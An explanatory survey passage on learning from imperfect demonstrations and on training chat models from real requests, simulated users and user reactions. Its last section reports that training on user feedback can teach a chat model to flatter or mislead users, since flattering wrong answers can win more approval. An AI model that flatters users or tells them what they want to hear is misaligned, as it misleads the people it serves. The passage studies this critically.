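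Estimating skill did help in a simulated course with three tasks, where each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task. When the demonstrators acted almost entirely at random in the other two tasks, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70, while the best demonstrator earned 0.44. When all three were expert at every task, ILEED earned 0.89 and the demonstrators earned 0.94, so estimating skill slightly reduced the reward when there were no faults to correct.

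### When a reward is available

Offline reinforcement learning uses fixed recordings in which every step has a reward, and the agent doesn't practise during training. Many versions estimate the value *Q* of each action from the reward that followed it and the best value available afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the right action in the weighting example led to coffee in 80 per cent of recordings and the wrong one in 20 per cent. With a reward of 1 for coffee and no discounting, their values are about 0.8 and 0.2. The agent picks the right action even though only 48 per cent of the recordings show it, and nobody has to know which demonstrators were careful.

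Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning an expert, even when it learns from worse data. The data must be sufficiently noisy, and the advantage is greatest in long tasks. One reason is that noisy recordings show what happens after both good and bad actions. An expert's recordings contain few bad actions, so they don't show which steps need care and which hardly matter.

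Results from human demonstrators have been less encouraging. In the robomimic table, IRIS did worse than the clone in every row, although it had access to rewards. Adding the four less skilled people to the two experienced ones lowered IRIS's success from 60.0 to 52.7 per cent but raised the clone's from 66.0 to 78.0 per cent. Kumar and colleagues' result depends on the task and the kind of noise, so these figures don't contradict it, but they show that human data can fail to meet its conditions.

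A typical failure comes from actions that nobody tried. Their estimated values are guesses, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours guesses that are too high. Many offline methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions, which also limits how far it can improve. A reward that leaves something out can cause a different failure. If the reward depends only on whether a mug is full, an agent has no reason to ask how many mugs people want.

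### Assuming the intended action was nearby

The method that Sagheb and Losey propose, Counter-BC, needs no scores, names or rewards. It assumes that people meant to do something close to what they did. For each recorded action *a*, it considers the set *C* of all actions within a distance Δ of it. The loss is

−Σ over recorded pairs Σ over *a*′ in *C* of π̂(*a*′|*s*) log π(*a*′|*s*),

where π̂ is the policy restricted to the set *C* and rescaled to sum to one. The loss is smallest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action in the set, whichever action that is. With Δ = 0, the set contains only the recorded action and the method is the same as ordinary cloning.

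For example, three people might move a paddle at speeds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in the same situation. With Δ = 0.25, the sets run from −0.05 to 0.45, from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.35 to 0.85. Any speed between 0.35 and 0.45 is in all three sets, so the policy can output 0.4, which nobody demonstrated. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, the same process also smooths out differences between nearby situations.

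Sagheb and Losey had 20 students teach a robot arm to hit an air-hockey puck and recorded two minutes of play from each. They trained 50 policies per method on samples from the combined recordings. Counter-BC's policies hit the puck significantly more often than those from ordinary cloning or two other methods for imperfect data. In simulation, Counter-BC improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 10 per cent for crossing an intersection, 39 per cent for balancing a pole and 21 per cent for robomimic's can task. The average improvement for car racing was 2,370 per cent, which suggests that ordinary cloning scored close to zero there.

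One of the other methods was a simplified form of ILEED that estimated skill without information about who gave each demonstration. On two of the four simulated tasks, it trailed Counter-BC by more than ordinary cloning did, so its skill estimates seem to have done more harm than good there. The third method, BCND, favours the most common actions. It sometimes did better than Counter-BC when a simulated teacher was usually right and occasionally acted at random, but it would fail in the weighting example, where the most common action is wrong.

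Counter-BC's failures follow from its assumption. If someone presses the wrong button, the intended action may lie well outside the set. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than an ordinary clone. Sagheb and Losey recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5 when the largest action has size 1, but the designer still has to choose one. They also warn that the policy will probably learn only one route if some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and only one goal if people have different goals.

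Counter-BC also needs a meaningful distance between actions. A steering angle of 12 degrees is close to one of 13, but there is no obvious way to measure how far picking up a saltshaker is from washing a mug. The method is therefore better suited to a robot's movements than to its choice of subgoals or words.

### Training on written criticism

A score can show that an action was bad but not how to correct it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use short descriptions that cover how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these descriptions from the situation and the action, using both expert and flawed demonstrations. It then stays fixed while the policy trains on the expert demonstrations with the loss

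cloning loss + λ × max(0, *L*_policy − *L*_expert).

*L*_policy measures how poorly the expert's description fits the policy's action, and *L*_expert does the same for the expert's own action. λ sets the weight of the criticism. If the expert moved towards the nearer block and the policy's action would probably attract the comment "move left", the extra loss pushes the policy towards the expert's action. The flawed demonstrations affect the policy only through the language model, so the policy does not have to copy them.

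Adding criticism to ordinary cloning raised success from 54.8 to 80.4 per cent on a task of putting a lid on a box, and from 34.4 to 47.2 per cent on a task of pushing two blocks. A diffusion policy without criticism reached 83.6 per cent on the block task, so the type of policy mattered much more than criticism there. On a task of fitting a peg into a tight hole, criticism raised the clone's success by less than a percentage point.

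The wording of the feedback may not matter much. On the box task, Yang and colleagues also gave the clone the same information as category labels, and it scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent when they reduced the information to a single reward. The clone therefore benefited from detailed feedback but didn't need it in sentences, although diffusion policies did slightly better with sentences than with categories.

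The criticism didn't come from people either, but from a hand-written program that used features such as the distance to an object, so somebody first had to define good progress for each task. When Yang and colleagues reworded the program's comments to be more varied and human-like, the clone's success rate on the box task fell from 80.4 to 68.0 per cent. When they shuffled the comments so that the criticism no longer matched the actions, the rate fell to 55.6 per cent, about the same as with no criticism.

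With comments from o4-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the figure was 55.2 per cent. The model agreed with the program on only 18.8 per cent of the advice about movement, though newer models may do better. Criticism from ordinary people would probably have both problems, since people vary their wording and don't always notice what went wrong.

### What filtering removes

The simplest method is to discard demonstrations that look bad. TEACh, for example, leaves out failed sessions. Whether such a filter is harmful depends on what it selects for.

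Suppose 30 out of 100 helpers ask how many mugs of coffee people want, and the question makes their sessions longer. If engineers keep only short sessions, they might keep 35 of the 70 without the question but only 6 of the 30 with it. The share with the question would then fall from 30 to about 15 per cent, so the engineers would be filtering out the question as if it were a fault, because it takes time.

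Keeping only successful sessions can increase the share in which the helper asks a question. Suppose helpers ask in 30 of 100 sessions, and 90 per cent of those who ask make the right amount of coffee, compared with 60 per cent of those who don't. Then 27 of the 69 successful sessions, or 39 per cent, contain a question. This works only if the measure of success includes the number of mugs, because asking brings no advantage when the measure checks only for one clean, full mug.

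Keeping only successful sessions can also remove unusual users. If 10 out of 100 users succeed 40 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 80 per cent of the time, the smaller group's share of the data falls from 10 per cent to 4/76, or about 5 per cent. The agent then has proportionally half as much evidence about the people who most needed help. Many of the blind users' photographs in VizWiz were too poor to answer questions from, so keeping only answered questions would have had this kind of effect.

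Filtering may also remove searching and recovery, since both make a session longer. Removing parts of a session can do less harm than removing whole sessions. If someone drops a mug and then picks it up properly, engineers can remove the drop and keep the recovery. Similarly, the mixed path rule for navigation kept people's walks only if they passed through the planner's end point.

The available measurements mostly concern success at the original task, and the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues kept only stretches of recording in which their program rated several actions in a row as good. For a robot that sweeps a block aside, requiring ten good actions instead of two raised the expert share of the data from 22.7 to 84.3 per cent, and the success rate of ordinary cloning from 53.3 to 94.7 per cent. On the box task, raising the requirement from five to ten lowered the clone's success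 rate from 87.3 to 84.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the robomimic data, by contrast, keeping only the demonstrations from the two experienced people lowered success by 12 points for the clone with memory and by about 5 points for ILEED. The filtered set was a third of the size of the full set, so the drops may reflect less variety, less data, or both.

Neither experiment tested whether filtering makes an agent ask fewer questions or serve unusual users worse, and neither included a person the robot could ask. A suitable test would train the same agent on filtered data and on an equally large random sample. It would report results separately for the kinds of users and situations that the filter mostly removed, because an average over all users could hide a large drop in performance for a small group.

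Adversarial imitation and learning from a ranked reward usually require the agent to practise during training, so the choice of method also depends on whether it can do so safely.

| Method | Extra information needed | Main assumption | Practice during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores (Wu and colleagues) | Scores for some recorded actions | Raters judge quality consistently | Yes |
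| Learned weights (Zhang and colleagues) | A few ranked demonstrations | A policy that agrees with the ranking is good at the task | Yes |
| T-REX | Ranked demonstrations | The learned reward holds beyond what people demonstrated | Yes |
| D-REX | None | Adding noise makes behaviour worse | Yes |
| ILEED (Beliaev and colleagues) | Who gave each demonstration | Less skilled people act more randomly | No |
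| Offline reinforcement learning | A reward for each step | The reward covers what matters, and the recordings include good actions | No |
| Counter-BC (Sagheb and Losey) | None | People share a goal and meant something close to what they did | No |
| Language critique (Yang and colleagues) | Descriptions of actions, and usually some expert demonstrations | The descriptions are accurate | No |

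## Should language models learn from real conversations or from expert-written answers?

Language models can learn from both. The user's messages determine which situations the model learns to handle, so they should resemble what real users write, while the assistant's answers should be good because the model learns to copy them. The messages and answers can come from different sources, and recent experiments mostly favour combining real requests with newly written answers.

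### What the model copies from a conversation

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on examples of an assistant answering users. This second step, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning on text. The situation is the conversation so far, and each action is the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If *x* is the conversation up to the user's latest message and the recorded answer consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, training looks for the policy parameters θ that

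maximise Σₜ log π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The user's words appear only in *x*, so the model learns to respond to them but not to produce them. Suppose someone types "coffe machine wont turn off" and gets a wrong answer. Training on this exchange helps the model handle misspelt requests without teaching it to misspell, but it also teaches the wrong answer. A developer can keep the message and replace the answer, much as the navigation agents took the destination from a person and the route from a planner.

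| User's messages | Strong answers | Weak or uneven answers |
|---|---|---|
| **From real use** | Real requests, answered again by specialists or a better model | Chat logs kept as recorded |
| **Written by people for the dataset** | Exercises with model answers by the same specialists | Requests and answers from hurried crowdworkers |
| **Generated by a model** | Requests and answers from a strong model | Requests and answers from a weak model |

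Replacing answers is harder after the first exchange. If the old answer gave a temperature in Fahrenheit and the user replied "in Celsius please", the reply no longer makes sense if the new answer already uses Celsius. Developers can avoid this by keeping only the first message, but they then lose the follow-ups, which *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses as a training signal.

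### Hired experts and borrowed answers, 2021 to 2023

A model trained to copy what people write also copies the mistakes they share. Lin, Hilton and Evans demonstrated this in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Larger models are better at predicting human text, including its popular errors.

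For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to write example answers for training OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 13,000 requests paired with the contractors' answers. The contractors wrote most of these requests themselves, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased theirs as instructions. The rest came from people trying out earlier versions of the models on a web page.

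Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on collections of academic language tasks, one on FLAN and one on T0, using about a million examples for each. On requests from OpenAI's customers, both did slightly worse than the model trained on the contractors' answers. One explanation is that the academic tasks were unlike real use. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. But both the requests and the answers differed between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

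After one pass through the data, the project's fine-tuned models began to get worse at predicting the contractors' answers to unseen requests, yet people rated the models' own answers more highly after further passes. As with robots, accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to performance. The contractors were also told to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. That presumably improved the answers, but it removed the situations in which an assistant most needs to ask what the user means.

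The final InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. But it was also trained on people's rankings of answers, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the contractors' demonstrations.

In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported that a large model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples could compete with some leading chat models in people's ratings. They argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

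*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, appeared the same month and showed a drawback of training on strong answers. They fine-tuned weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the results highly, but the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities when the copied answers did not cover the task well. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, which can make a weak model seem better than it is, particularly to judges who don't check the facts.

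### The same requests with better answers

Most public research on real requests now uses chat logs. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that users agreed to share. Its users make ambiguous requests and switch languages mid-conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that a successor contains about 4.8 million conversations. People who agree to share their chats may differ from those who don't.

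The answers in these logs become outdated quickly. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection of a million conversations between people and 25 chat models, recorded around 2023. They removed toxic conversations and duplicates and kept only the first message of each conversation, which left about 454,000 requests. They then used a newer model, Llama-3.1-405B, to generate new answers to all of them.

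Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the original and the new answers. They tested it with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks on which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The model scored 4.10 with the original answers and 6.82 with the new ones. Choosing the best recorded answer where people had made the same request more than once raised the original score only to 4.15, presumably because the log contained no much better answer for most requests.

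The student still scored well below the model it copied, which got 8.33. Better answers reduced the demonstrator's shortfall, but a copying loss remained.

Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, varied the answers more systematically by having more than 50 open models respond to WildChat's users. They then fine-tuned six copies of the same small model, each on 250,000 conversations from a different one of these models. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, the fine-tuned models' win rates ranged from 13.4 to 41.0 per cent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, they all scored between 28 and 31 per cent. This resembles the pattern in *The False Promise*, where the source of the copied answers affected how a model presented its answers much more than its knowledge.

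The best source of answers was hard to predict. The largest source model, with 104 billion parameters, produced the student with the lowest AlpacaEval score, below the student of a 7-billion-parameter model. Feuer and Hegde also compared two strong models on six benchmarks and found that the better model produced the better student only half the time, no better than chance. A developer therefore has to train on a source's answers to find out how useful they are.

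Training on a mix of answers from several models worked no better than the average of training on each model's answers alone. Feuer and Hegde cite earlier evidence that varied requests help, and conclude that developers should look for varied requests and high-quality answers. For training robots, Belkhale and colleagues similarly advised seeking varied situations only as long as the actions stay consistent.

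*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still uses this recipe, pairing 300,000 WildChat requests with answers from a model that has a written set of principles in its instructions. These experiments show that better answers help, but none compares a strong model's answers with those of human specialists, so they don't show that people no longer need to write answers.

### Real requests or generated ones?

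Testing the effect of users' requests requires changing the requests while keeping the answers the same. Ma and colleagues came close to this by comparing their data with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a chat model writes both the requests and the answers. To generate a request, the model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and continues with a plausible one.

Training on real requests led to higher MT-Bench scores than training on generated ones when the same model wrote the answers to both. With 200,000 examples in each dataset and answers from Gemma-2-27B, the scores were 6.50 for real requests and 5.82 for generated ones. With 49,052 examples in each and answers from Llama-3.1-405B, they were 6.20 and 5.61. Repeated measurements typically varied by about 0.1, but they all came from one trained model per dataset, so they don't show how much the scores would change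 with a second training run.

The choice of examples may explain part of the second gap. Ma and colleagues started with more than 450,000 real requests and kept the 49,052 whose answers another model rated highest. They then compared this top-rated ninth with a dataset that was small to begin with. The first comparison is probably fairer, because they followed Magpie's own filtering strategy and the Gemma version of Magpie is also filtered.

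In both comparisons, using real requests added 0.6 to 0.7 points, while replacing the logged answers added more than 2.5. Each gain depends on what was replaced, so these results don't show that answers matter four times as much as requests. The logged answers came from a mixture of models that were already out of date, while Magpie's requests are among the best that anyone has generated. Real requests might have added much more if they had been compared with a poor set.

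One of the four models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned, OLMo-2-13B, scored higher overall with Magpie (6.85) than with real requests (6.49). This version of Magpie contains multi-turn conversations, while the real requests were all single messages. OLMo did better with real requests on the first turn of each task (7.50 compared with 7.16) but much worse on the follow-up (5.39 compared with 6.50). Ma and colleagues regard the first-turn result as sufficient support for their data. But real users do follow up, so a dataset of only their opening messages leaves out part of what an assistant has to do.

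Real requests can also lose their authenticity when translated. Ma and colleagues machine-translated the English requests into Japanese and generated Japanese answers. Fine-tuning on these made five models much better at following Japanese instructions, but the models still lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture, perhaps because few of the original users had asked about Japan.

Real requests are also not always more varied. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users drawn at random from WildChat were not necessarily more diverse than the invented users in recent synthetic datasets. However, WildChat was large enough for the researchers to select a more diverse group from it.

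In the same work, a system tried to infer facts about users from their conversations, and people judged its conclusions less valid for real conversations than for synthetic ones. A measure of diversity would miss this difference. One cause was that the system mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, a system might read a request for a fictional cover letter and conclude that the user has five years of marketing experience. This seldom happens with invented users, so a system developed on them may look more reliable than it is.

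### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often begin with an incomplete request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on such requests. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

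In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. When the whole problem is given at once, the assistant can work out that eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and mentions the melting last. An assistant that answers as soon as it knows Jay's speed and target will say three hours.

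Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the models received instructions in pieces instead of complete, and every model got worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 93.0 per cent of the database tasks when it received the whole request and 46.0 per cent when the request came in pieces. The models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the problem.

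Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model to separate ability from reliability. With split requests, the models' scores in their best runs fell by 16 per cent, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on average. So the models could often do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation happened to go.

The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution even after the user had supplied the real details. This resembles compounding error, because a wrong answer stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for the next one. One cause may be training on single, complete requests, which provide no examples of recovering from an early mistake. However, Laban and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the training data.

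Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete requests and 59.1 with requests split across several messages. When the user repeated all the earlier details in every message, the score rose to 65.3. A single summary at the end raised it to 76.6, but in a real conversation it is not possible to tell in advance which message will be the last.

Splitting every request as finely as possible is harsher than most real conversations, but in a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. In other ways the simulated user was unusually helpful. It stayed on the subject and, if the conversation went on long enough, supplied everything the assistant needed, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations could be worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

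### Simulated users that are too easy to help

Simulated users are a third source of conversations, along with real logs and written examples. Developers use them because an assistant can be trained on thousands of conversations with a simulator, which, unlike a log, can respond to whatever the assistant says. The simulator is usually a chat model instructed to play the user.

Chat models are bad at playing the user because their training has made them behave like assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in this role. The simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question in 61 per cent of these conversations.

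Naous and colleagues instead trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 WildChat conversations with the roles reversed. The sum of logarithms now covers the user's words, and the assistant's answers appear only in the situation. This model should reproduce vague wording and half-finished thoughts, because the goal is to behave as people do. UserLM-8b tried to answer its own question in only 6 per cent of the quiz conversations. Its opening messages were about as varied as people's, and it was much better than the chat models at predicting when a real user would stop.

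With GPT-4o as the assistant, the average score on mathematics and coding tasks was 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76 per cent of the information in the original task, compared with about 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the original task. This may have made some tasks harder, and no people did the same tasks for comparison.

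Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared real people with simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent changes flights or handles returns for a customer normally played by a language model. In their study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

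The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. The simulators made the tasks easier by supplying names and order numbers at once and seldom complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with about 15 and 29 per cent of people's messages.

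In this setting, UserLM-8b resembled the human participants less than the best simulator did. On a 100-point index of resemblance, it scored 62.0, the best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b gave almost twice as many identifying details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's trouble following a complicated role. A simulator that makes an assistant fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

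The human participants were not fully authentic customers either. Like the crowdworkers in MultiWOZ, they followed a written card with a goal and constraints, and they had no real flight at stake. They could still judge how the conversation felt, and they often disagreed with the benchmark. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic rule marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as successes. The participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer cannot see whether the database has changed correctly.

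### What an assistant learns from an unrealistic user

Easy conversations inflate an assistant's score when used for testing and can leave it unprepared when used for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. Language models scored the conversations by the same rubric in every condition, so the standard for a good answer stayed fixed while the situations varied.

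The simplest simulator was a chat model playing a user. The second took its opening message from WildChat and generated the rest, and the third had a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth, like UserLM-8b, was trained on WildChat users' messages. The table shows the assistants' scores out of 100 with two of these simulators, and the percentage of requirements they met on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests that are not in WildChat's public release.

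| Simulated user in training | Score with the simple role-player | Score with the simulator trained on real users | WildBench requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1 |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6 |
| Role-player with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7 |
| Trained on real users' messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5 |

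All four trained assistants looked about equally good when tested with the simple role-player, but the best and worst differed by almost 10 points when tested with the more realistic partner. A developer who trains and tests with the same role-player would see a gain of 20 points and have no sign that only 2.5 of them carry over to WildBench.

A real first message alone closed about 3 points of the 8-point gap between the simple role-player and the simulator trained on real users. The rest depended on how users continued the conversation. With realistic follow-ups, the gap between the assistant trained on real openings and the one trained on realistic users widened as conversations got longer. Suh and colleagues compare this to compounding error.

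The WildBench result is somewhat biased towards the last simulator, because the benchmark and the simulator both come from WildChat. In a more independent study, 283 people each chose a writing task, such as a blog post, and compared two assistants' replies over at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the simple role-player to the original 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with realistic users to the original 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3 per cent of the time.

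Using a larger model for the simulator trained on real messages raised the share of WildBench requirements met from 61.5 to 64.8 per cent, but using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant improvement. A more capable chat model writes more fluently, but that doesn't make it more like a real person, who may forget to mention details such as a deadline.

Realistic users helped most with open-ended work, with an advantage over the role-player of 12.9 points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing. There was no significant difference for mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding problems usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on ability than on finding out what the user wants. The assistants tested all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may need less practice with awkward users.

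This is the most direct evidence that the user's side of the training data should be authentic, because the researchers changed nothing else. It doesn't mean that an assistant should copy people's answers, because the assistant learned to handle realistic users from a reward for good replies rather than from recorded human replies.

### Recordings of experts at work

The answers would not need replacing if an expert had given them in the original conversation, as when a skilled professional helps a real client. A recording would also include the questions that an expert-written answer leaves out.

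Developers have used such recordings in tutoring, for example. *TeachLM* (2025) describes fine-tuning leading language models on data from real tutors and their students. The developers also trained a simulated student on what real students had said, and used it to test the models. The models fell short of human tutors on six measures of conversation and teaching before fine-tuning, and improved on all six afterwards.

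Team members who posed as students found that the fine-tuned tutor wrote less and let the student speak more. It asked fewer questions, but more of them were open-ended, and it found out about the student's background before teaching. A dataset of single questions and ideal answers could hardly contain examples of these habits. The evidence is preliminary because the human testers worked on the project and a simulated student cannot show whether real students learn more.

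Recordings of professionals, like a planner's routes, can reflect information that the model doesn't see. A tutor may skip a topic because she remembers the student mastered it last month. If the model sees only today's transcript, it can learn to skip the topic with students who have never studied it. To prevent this, the developer would have to record what the tutor knew as well as what she said.

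## What happens when a chat model learns from its users' reactions?

A chat model can learn better answers from its users' reactions, but it can also learn to flatter or mislead them. Most of the measured gains are modest or depend on another model to filter the reactions, and models did most of the evaluation. Careless reactions average out as the data grow, but if users tend to reward agreement or thank an assistant that failed, more of that data makes the model worse.

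### What a reaction might mean

After a company releases a chat model, nobody writes expert answers to the new requests, but users keep reacting to its answers. Some press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Most give only implicit feedback, which is ordinary behaviour that a developer can use to guess whether an answer was good.

| Reaction | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
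| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer agreed with the user |
| Rephrased request | The answer missed the point | The user saw that the request was unclear |
| Correction | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong or has changed their mind |
| Edit to a draft | The edited version is better | The edit suits only this user |
| Leaving the chat | The user was satisfied | The user gave up |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. GPT-4o labelled 26.5 per cent of them as new attempts at an earlier request with feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent were attempts with feedback. But this category is broad. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how its social classes see the custom, which could be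 a follow-up question rather than another attempt at the first.

Programs are also unreliable at finding feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. The model chose the correct label out of six 49 per cent of the time and found 36 per cent of the feedback.

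### From one correction to a training example

Suppose a folder contains last year's budget and this year's. A user types "summarise the budget file", the assistant summarises last year's, and the user replies "no, I meant the other file". Jin and colleagues' main method would process this exchange as follows:

1. A language model classifies the reply as feedback and not as a new request.
2. The chat model rewrites its answer with the reply in view, and now summarises this year's budget.
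3. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, rates both versions. If the rewrite scores lower, the program discards it.
4. The chat model trains to prefer the rewrite, *y*⁺, to the original answer, *y*⁻, given only the conversation up to the original request and a short profile of the user.

The loss in step 4 is

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where π₀ is the model before training, β sets the strength of the preference and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). It has the same form as the loss for ranked demonstrations, and it falls as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original.

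*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* skips the rewriting. It takes the original answer and compares the probability of each word before and after the model has seen the user's reply:

reward for a word = log [π(word | request, reply) / π(word | request)],

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the answer. If the model gave "last" a probability of 0.6 at first and gives it 0.03 after reading the correction, the reward is log 0.05, or about −3. Words that the correction doesn't affect get a reward near zero. A thumbs-down is much cruder, because it marks the whole answer as bad.

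All of these methods can teach the model the wrong lesson from the correction. The original request didn't say which file the user meant, so the best response may have been to ask. But the rewrite uses the user's later reply, which the model won't have when the next user makes the same request. The model may therefore learn to guess this year's budget instead of asking, like a clone of a planner that knew the answer.

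A correction may also apply only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified only 47.9 per cent that way. A human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these classifications. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that one message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable reason for a lasting change.

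### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose that 70 per cent of users would approve of a correct answer and 50 per cent of a wrong one. If users press the wrong button one time in five, approval of the correct answer falls to

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent,

while approval of the wrong one stays at 50. With 100 ratings of each, the correct answer comes out ahead about 96 per cent of the time. With 10,000 it practically always does.

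Now suppose that everyone presses the button they mean to, but the wrong answer flatters them, which raises its approval to 75 per cent. With 100 ratings of each answer, the wrong one gets the higher approval rate about four times in five, and with 10,000 it almost always does. More data entrenches this bias, just as it entrenches a mistake that most demonstrators share.

### How much do models improve?

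Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users. They tested it on later requests from 100 users, and OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original. As a control, they trained another copy on answers the model regenerated without seeing the user's reaction.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
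|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Answers regenerated without the reaction | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Answers rewritten with the reaction | 52.0 | 35.2 |

The control model, trained without the reactions, made most of the improvement. The reactions added about 6 points on the users' own requests and almost nothing on AlpacaEval, where the judge was also a language model. Ten people who also compared answers preferred the model trained with reactions to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time. They did not compare it with the control, so their votes don't measure how much the reactions contributed.

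The filter mattered most. Without it, the gain on users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues conclude that the reactions are noisy, and mention harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier request. The result doesn't show whether the filter helped by removing noise or bias, since a reward model can remove both. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers also replaced the assistant's side of the conversations with answers from Llama, so the users' complaints were about different answers from the ones in the training data.

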